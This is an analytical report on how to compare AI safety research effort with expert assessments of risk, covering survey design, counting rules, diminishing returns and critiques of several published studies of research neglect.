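The "+ 1" stands for the new effort a funder might add. The formula assumes every effort on a project contributes equally, so a project with four existing efforts scores a fifth of what it would score with none.

Only two projects made the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance (46.89), but its cost-effectiveness was 0.18. A public hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness (2.29), with an importance of only 8.75. A funder could therefore draw very different priorities from the same experts' answers, depending on which ranking they used.

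The importance scale also affects the scores. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. If ten experts all rate a project 4, its score is 10. If three of them switch to 5, the score rises to 37, although the average original rating rises only from 4 to 4.3. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion can amplify extreme ratings.

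Still, the two surveys agree in places. Both found that confidential computing, which protects a model's weights and data while the hardware is processing them, is important but hard to advance cheaply. Because the surveys used different questions and formulas, agreement between their panels is better evidence than a project's exact position on either list.

### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working on existential risk, asked attendees about resources as well as risks. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to make their answers public.

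Respondents rated whether the community working on existential risks should, on the current margin, direct more or fewer resources to various risk categories and fields, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more for it. "Better futures", roughly work on making the long-term future good rather than only avoiding catastrophe, averaged +0.51.

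Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, which hides a split. Respondents who gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards fewer. (The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate over 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.)

In a separate question, respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 percent.

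#### Why the two answers don't join up

It is tempting to combine these results into one story, in which attendees worry more about human takeover than before, technical research doesn't help with that, and so money should move from research to policy. But the survey never asked which sub-fields help against which risks. Imagine three respondents who all want more resources for human takeover and slightly fewer for misaligned takeover, and who all choose advocacy, policy and China-US relations:

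| | Belief about technical safety research | If they grew more worried about human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | It helps only against misaligned AI | They would have no new reason to fund it |
| Respondent B | It helps against both risks but has enough money for now | They might want to expand it |
| Respondent C | It helps against misaligned AI but makes human takeover easier | They might want to cut some of it |

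These respondents gave identical answers, but a funder who knew their reasons would treat the answers differently. Respondent C believes in the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

The limit of three choices makes the 15 percent harder to interpret. Technical research could have come tenth even if every respondent wanted it to grow, as long as most considered three other sub-fields more urgent.

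A few respondents partly explained in comments how they mapped research areas to risks. One described information security, biosecurity and nuclear security as the ways to avoid takeover risk. An analyst matching sub-fields to risks by name would probably have put biosecurity under pandemics and missed this link. Another respondent saw digital sentience, the question of whether AI systems have experiences that matter morally, as a subset of better futures. That respondent's vote for better futures could include work on digital sentience, while others may have treated the two as separate. Categories can therefore still overlap when experts are asked about resources.

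#### Objections to the survey

After the organisers published the results, one critic argued that respondents had understood "on the current margin" in different ways. Some probably assumed the total budget could grow, so they could ask for more of everything. Others probably assumed a fixed budget, where more for one category means less for another.

The survey should have stated whether the budget was fixed or growing, because this could change the meaning of the result for misaligned takeover. Suppose that 30 respondents assumed a fixed budget and gave it an average of −1, while the other 29 assumed a growing budget and gave it an average of +0.75. The overall average would be −0.14, the published figure. But a funder with new money should listen to the 29, who wanted part of it to go to misalignment, while a funder who has to move existing money should listen to the 30.

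The critic also said that the organisers had selected attendees partly for agreement with one cluster of ideas, which covered perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. In the critic's view, the poll mostly amplified existing voices. Before attendees answered, widely read memos by prominent people had argued for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put some of these memos on the reading list.

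The organisers accepted that an event about existential risk attracts certain kinds of people, but thought the critic overstated the influence of the memos. They had highlighted some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and memos about risks from aligned AI got many votes. They also thought many attendees had formed their views earlier and probably completed the survey before reading the memos, though the organisers didn't have full data on this.

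Their reply addressed only part of the objection about selection. Another commenter pointed out that several groups care about existential risk but don't share the cluster's outlook, such as campaigners for a pause in AI development and many academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee estimated that about half of the groups on that commenter's list were decently represented. The survey is therefore useful evidence of what one influential network wanted in early 2026, but much weaker evidence of what experts in general want.

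The dispute about the memos would be easier to settle if the organisers had recorded when each person answered and what that person had read by then. Better still, the organisers could have closed the survey before releasing any memos.

### What direct questions gain and lose

Experts can consider information that a count of papers leaves out. They may know that a company has a large unpublished project, that a promising method has stalled, or that a field has money but nobody to hire. They can also judge what the next grant would achieve, while a count covers only past work. Asking them also avoids having to divide papers among risks, for example by deciding whether a paper on probes counts as half a paper on misuse.

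An expert who says that interpretability deserves more money still needs some idea of which dangers it reduces, by how much, and how large those dangers are. Readers can't check these judgments if the expert gives only an overall rating, whereas they can find and correct a wrong cell in a coder's table.

Direct ratings are also hard to update. If new evidence makes misalignment look twice as likely, someone with a mapping can change one number and recalculate, but someone with only overall ratings has to run the survey again. O'Brien and colleagues noted that new challenges had already emerged since their survey closed, including some from models trained to reason at length before answering.

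These drawbacks may not matter much for a small grant within one field. A funder choosing between two evaluation projects, for example, would probably learn more from a few well-informed opinions than from an elaborate table. The hidden mapping matters more when a funder compares different fields or wants to know whether a particular risk is neglected.

### A question that exposes the mapping

Survey designers can draw on experts' knowledge and still see which risks an agenda addresses by asking about its effect on each risk separately. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) did this for safeguards in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats from weapons of mass destruction and other dangers to public health,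 and harmful discrimination.

Experts' answers varied by risk, and more for some measures than for others. Depending on the risk, 51 to 84 percent agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would help, compared with 66 to 75 percent for protecting whistleblowers. A single rating for each measure would have hidden this variation across risks.

The method takes more of the experts' time. Uuk and colleagues asked for 108 ratings, and 29 people began the survey without finishing it. Respondents also wanted specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen. Because they had to assume that a competent regulator would enforce each measure, the results may be too optimistic.

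Survey designers could ask experts, "If this agenda received an extra $10 million over the next two years, by what percentage would that raise or lower the chance of this scenario?" They should define each scenario, accept "no effect" and "don't know" as answers, and ask who would use the research and for what decision. Experts would also estimate the chance of each scenario and rank the agendas overall.

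Suppose an expert puts the chance of a misuse catastrophe at 10 percent and of a misalignment catastrophe at 5 percent, and gives these answers:

| Agenda | Effect on misuse | Effect on misalignment | Total reduction in percentage points | Expert's overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1% lower | 4% lower | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 1 |
| Evaluations | 4% lower | 2% lower | 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 | 2 |
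| Robustness | 3% lower | 1% lower | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 3 |

The expert ranks interpretability first, but it comes last by their own estimates. They may consider a misalignment catastrophe much worse than a misuse one, expect interpretability's benefits to come after the period in the question, or have ranked by habit. A follow-up question can help determine which. An ordinary survey would record only the ranking, so nobody would notice the mismatch. Comparing the totals also means assuming that the two catastrophes don't overlap and are equally bad, so the survey should ask about severity as well.

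Such small percentages are hard to estimate, and experts may make up numbers because the form requires them. A scale from "much lower" to "much higher" would be easier to answer and would still show the direction of each effect, but the analyst could no longer calculate totals. Percentages may suit a small panel with time to discuss its answers, while the scale may suit a large survey.

The number of questions is manageable if the list of risks is short. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey each assessed about ten areas, which meant about 20 ratings. Asking how $10 million for each area would affect three risks would take 30 ratings, plus the estimates of each risk. Using all 24 Delphi categories would take 240 ratings, which few people would finish.

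A shorter list of agendas would also help. If 53 experts each assess ten agendas from a list of 35, and the agendas are assigned evenly, each agenda will get about 15 assessments. Some experts would then have to rate work outside their speciality, so the survey should record how well they know each agenda. These records would also help show whether specialists rate their own fields more highly than other informed people do.

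## Comparing research effort with expert assessments of risk

Suppose a panel of experts divides 100 points among the three risks in the invented portfolio, in proportion to the harm it expects from each. It gives 40 to misalignment, 35 to misuse and 25 to structural risks. The table compares these points with the portfolio's 100 researcher-years under each counting rule, with the gap between the two in brackets.

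| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' points | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Single counting | 45 (+5) | 50 (+15) | 5 (−20) |
| Full counting, as a share of all counts | 45 (+5) | 38 (+3) | 17 (−8) |
| Equal split | 50 (+10) | 35 (0) | 15 (−10) |
| Weighted split | 53 (+13) | 39 (+4) | 8 (−17) |

The full-counting row shows shares of links, not of research, but analysts often calculate such shares, and people would object to a finding that did not hold for this row. The raw full counts of 95, 80 and 35 are unsuitable for this comparison because each is higher than the experts' points, so every risk would seem to get more than its share.

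### Which findings survive

Structural risks receive less research effort than the expert assessments imply in every row, by 8 to 20 points. The order of the other two risks reverses under single counting. The surplus for misuse ranges from zero to 15 points, so an analyst cannot conclude that misuse receives too much effort.

Agreement among the four rules supports the finding, but a critic could always propose a fifth, so a better test is how extreme a rule would have to be to overturn it. Structural risks have 5 researcher-years of dedicated work, and the only other agenda that serves them is evaluations, with 30. To overturn the finding, a rule would have to raise their total to 25 by crediting them with 20 of those 30, or two thirds of all evaluation work. The equal split credits them with a third and the weighted split with a tenth. Readers who know what evaluation teams do can judge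 whether two thirds is believable, which it isn't if most teams test for hacking, weapons knowledge and deception.

The same test shows why the portfolio supports no finding about the other two risks. Misalignment reaches its 40 points if a coder credits it with 25 of the 80 shared researcher-years, and misuse reaches its 35 points with 35 of those years. Reasonable coders could easily assign more or less than these amounts.

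The structural finding has two other weak points, the first of which is that the search may have missed relevant research. The shortfall would disappear if the count had missed about 13 researcher-years of structural work under an equal split, or about 27 under single counting. Missing 13 is quite possible, because people who study how AI affects institutions often publish in law, economics or political science, where a search for "AI safety" won't find their work.

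The shortfall also depends on the benchmark, and would disappear in at least one row if the experts' points for structural risks dropped below 17. A different crosswalk could cause that drop even if the experts' assessments stayed the same. In the earlier crosswalk of five Delphi categories, all the structural points came from power centralization and competitive dynamics. If a coder instead classified power centralization as deliberate misuse and moved competitive dynamics to the notes as a cause, structural risks would have no points.

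### Why a gap is not yet a misallocation

A funder who wants to reduce harm as much as possible should compare what the next researcher-year would achieve against each risk. If it would achieve more against misuse than against structural risks, the funder should move effort to misuse until another year would achieve as much against one risk as against any other. The resulting shares of effort may be very different from the experts' points. Many people instead assume that effort should match risk, and Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, as advising organisations to allocate mitigation effort in proportion to expected harm.

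The best way to divide funding depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they don't diminish, proportional shares are wasteful. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, imagines a funder with $12 million. Each million spent on a disease gives every patient who has it one more healthy year. Seventy-five patients have a disease that takes 40 healthy years from each of them, and 25 have one that takes 20. Dividing the money in proportion to the total burden gains 815 healthy years. Spending it all on the first disease gains 900 and does more for the patients who are worst off.

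Returns to research usually diminish because people solve the easy problems first. Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, argues that these returns tend to be logarithmic, meaning each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The argument assumes that a field contains many unrelated problems whose difficulty ranges from days of work to decades, with about as many problems at each order of magnitude. If harder problems are no more valuable on average, solving the ten-year problems adds about as much benefit as solving the one-year problems but takes ten times the work. The argument fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

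If returns to effort are logarithmic and all risks are equally tractable, the value of the next researcher-year spent on a risk is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the effort already spent on it. That value is equal across risks when effort is proportional to risk, so in this special case dividing effort in proportion to risk is best.

#### An example with unequal tractability

Take the equal-split figures as present effort, and suppose that each doubling of effort removes a tenth of a risk's original size. One more researcher-year then achieves most against structural risks. If a doubling removes only 4 percent of structural risk, it achieves least there:

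| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present effort in researcher-years | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Size of the risk in points | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Points removed by one more year, equal tractability | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Points removed by one more year, structural risks at 4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Best division of 100 years, equal tractability | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Best division of 100 years, structural risks at 4% | 47 | 41 | 12 |

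In the second case, structural risks already receive more than the optimal share of research effort, although their current share is 10 percentage points below the experts' figure. The next year of research should go to structural risks only if doubling the effort on them would remove more than about 6 percent of the risk.

The shape of the curve can matter as much. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum, the funder Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it used a flatter curve for GiveWell, which recommends charities. Doubling the effort halves the value of the next unit on a logarithmic curve but cuts it by only 23 percent on the flatter one, where that value is proportional to effort to the power −0.375.

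The flatter the curve, the more effort should go to the largest risks. With this curve, the best amount of effort to spend on a risk is proportional to its size raised to the power 1 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.7. For three equally tractable risks of 40, 35 and 25 points, that gives shares of about 50%, 35% and 14%, almost exactly the portfolio's shares under an equal split. The structural shortfall would then not be a mistake. Nobody has measured which curve fits AI safety research, so an analyst should try more than one.

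Funders also pay for agendas, each of which may address several risks. Suppose a year of evaluations research reduces each risk half as much as a year dedicated to that risk would. If the risks are equally tractable, the year of evaluations removes 0.24 points in total, slightly more than a year spent on structural risks alone. Shared work can therefore be the best response even when only one risk's column shows a gap.

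#### What else the gap leaves out

Information on tractability is scarce. The Delphi study didn't ask about it, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their design can't show whether the experts' estimates fell under assumed pragmatic mitigations because the risks were tractable, because mitigations were already under way, or because the higher estimates had more room to fall. In the AI security ratings that Gekker and colleagues collected, only information sharing and a risk framework for AI agents stayed in the top ten once the team allowed for effort and existing work.

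Spending by other funders can turn a shortfall into a surplus. In 2018, according to Millum, British government funders spent 13.2 percent of their disease-specific research money on cancer, which caused 19.7 percent of the country's burden of disease. Including charities raises cancer's share of the combined spending to about 26 percent, more than its share of the burden. A foundation that spends little on misuse may likewise be responding sensibly to what AI companies spend on it.

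Millum also argues that funders should consider the burden expected when the research takes effect. Dementia, for example, caused 3.5 percent of deaths worldwide in 2016 but is projected to cause 7.1 percent in 2060. By the same reasoning, the Delphi panel's five-year horizon is better suited to research on this year's safeguards than to work on a theory that may take a decade to become useful.

Some risks mainly need remedies other than research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that critical research remains to be done, but it doesn't claim that scientific progress is sufficient for managing the risks, or even the main bottleneck. The limits of research matter most for structural risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the persistent danger from inequality and concentrated power to market structure, which they consider a matter for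 competition policy, labour protection and governance. If a government responded by strengthening its competition authority, a count of researcher-years would not include that work.

### Proportional shares as a warning sign

Dividing effort in proportion to risk is still a decent starting point for someone who knows roughly how large the risks are and little else. Cotton-Barratt conjectures that when people know the benefit of solving each problem but not its difficulty, they should work on all the problems in parallel and allocate resources in proportion to the benefits. The logarithmic approximation behind this conjecture can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and structural research, with 5 researcher-years in the portfolio, may well be near its beginning.

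A gap between research effort and assessed risk is best treated as a reason to investigate. Millum, who defends a version of proportional funding that gives extra weight to severe diseases, describes the task as telling "a justified deviation from a problematic mismatch". For example, the National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) compared spending by the US National Institutes of Health with the burden of 59 diseases. Back pain and headaches got little money relative to their burden, perhaps because pain is subjective and hard to study. HIV got a lot relative to its burden in the United States, though perhaps not relative to its burden worldwide. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, had low funding for its burden in many separate analyses, which makes it a good candidate for a closer look.

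Some reasons for a gap in AI research also justify it better than others. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots or loss of skills. Of the five reasons it suggests, two could partly justify the gap: these harms are hard to identify, and other problems are easier to make progress on. The other three (regulation, commercial incentives and academics' tendency to follow industry) don't show that more research would be unproductive.

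Even here, the size of the gap depends on which expert ranking is used. Overreliance on AI, the closest Delphi category, came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity, so the 10 papers look like a much more worrying shortfall under the first ranking.

### Two published comparisons

The same tests apply to published claims of neglect. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks that US state committees on AI discuss with those in the research literature. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in research by five AI companies and six American universities. Neither paper used expert estimates of how large the risks are.

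| | State committee reports | Generative AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A document | A paper, divided among its authors' institutions |
| Labels | One or more of the AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains for each risk mentioned | One of eight topics for each safety paper, plus keyword searches for eight high-risk areas |
| Counting rule | Full, with any mention counted | Single for topics, while a paper can match several keyword areas |
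| Benchmark | The share of 65 research documents that mention the risk | None, though lawsuits and companies' own warnings support the choice of areas |

#### What state committees leave out

Migineishvili and colleagues found that none of the 18 committee reports mentions AI systems pursuing their own goals in conflict with human ones, while 48 percent of the research documents do. This comparison measures policymakers' attention, not research effort, but its logic is the same.

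The zero would stay the same under any other counting rule, because the researchers counted every mention, however brief, and a stricter rule could only lower the figures. However, the contrast is weaker when categories are merged. The Repository groups this risk with five others, including lack of robustness and lack of transparency, and 61 percent of the committee reports mention at least one of the six, compared with 75 percent of the research documents. That gap would close if three more committee reports mentioned any of the six.

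An opposite finding is less reliable. Half of the committee reports mention AI systems that perform worse for some groups, compared with 17 percent of the research documents. Migineishvili and colleagues allowed one risk from a report to count under several subdomains, whereas the Repository's coders had put each risk only under the most relevant one. Migineishvili and colleagues give the example of a system that learns social biases from its training data, which they count under both unfair discrimination and unequal performance. Some of the 33-point difference may therefore come from the different counting rules, and measuring how much would require a recount with one rule.

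The benchmark also favors the literature, as the researchers acknowledge, because the Repository's documents were written to classify AI risks and the committees' reports were not. The committees do worse when compared with the Delphi ranking, which reflects severity instead of mentions. Of the panel's five most severe risks, only false information appears in as many as eight reports. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization each appear in three or fewer. The conclusion that the committees largely overlook the most severe risks therefore still holds with this benchmark, but the conclusion about unequal performance needs more work.

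#### How large the deployment gap is

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They report that only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers deal with high-stakes deployment areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

The team used fractional counting to divide credit for papers among institutions, not among risks. For topics, they used single counting, which makes deployment research look smaller. Several papers on sycophancy, for instance, went under alignment, although users encounter flattery after release. When the team had two AI models reread the papers on testing and evaluation, the models classified roughly 15 to 35 percent as dealing substantively with issues after deployment. Full counting would add those papers to the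 deployment total.

The 4 and 6 percent come from the keyword searches and are shares of *all* generative AI papers, including those that only try to make models more capable. The study also gives the proportion of papers in each area that count as safety research. Those proportions imply that about 114 of 693 safety papers, or 16 percent, concern the high-stakes areas, if papers are divided by authorship and any overlap between areas is ignored. A figure closer to 16 than to 4 percent is therefore a better estimate of how safety researchers spend their time.

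Even 16 percent may be too low, because the keywords are narrow. The medical keywords covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so the search would miss an abstract that discussed diagnosing patients without using any of those terms.

The contrast between companies and universities still holds for misinformation and medicine but reverses for accuracy, which covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding errors. Accuracy accounts for 1.6 percent of company papers and 0.8 percent of university papers. Companies have a commercial reason to study accuracy, and they may do unpublished work on the other areas.

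The general direction of the finding is plausible, since most evaluation papers don't deal with deployment even if 35 percent do. But without a benchmark, nobody can tell whether 4, 16 or 35 percent is too little. Strauss and colleagues think concern about existential risk has drawn researchers away from everyday harms, while Silva counted just 1.3 percent of safety papers as work on catastrophic risk. The two studies seem to contradict each other mainly because they differ in how they treat research that serves several risks. Strauss and colleagues attribute alignment and evaluation research in general to existential concerns, while Silva's 1.3 percent excludes most of it.

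### What a sound report should show

Readers could have settled most of these questions quickly if every comparison came with the following:

- The full table of agendas and risks, with the type and sign of each route.
- Dedicated and shared work in separate columns, so that readers can see how much of each figure depends on the counting rule.
- Results under at least three counting rules, applied in the same way to both sides if the benchmark is also a count.
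- The crosswalk from the survey's categories to the table's columns, including the defensible alternatives and what each does to the result.
- The threshold that would overturn each finding. For the structural shortfall, the report would give the two thirds of evaluation work, the 13 missed researcher-years and the 17 expert points.
- The data, meaning the list of papers or teams with every label, the search terms, and the experts' individual answers where they have agreed to share them.

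Small differences also need a margin of error. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares risks that developers and researchers describe with harms reported in the news. It used a language model to label each incident three times, kept only the categories that came up at least twice, and calculated confidence intervals for the differences between sources. Repeated labelling catches random errors but not mistakes the model makes every time.

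Publishing the data matters most when readers disagree about values. The National Academies suggest a shared repository with several measures of disease burden and unmet need, which organisations could use to draw up lists based on their own priorities. Saeri and colleagues have put their survey data online, which provides part of the material for a similar repository in AI safety. With such a repository, a funder who cares mainly about extinction and one who cares mainly about harm in the next five years could start from the same labelled research and weight the risks differently.
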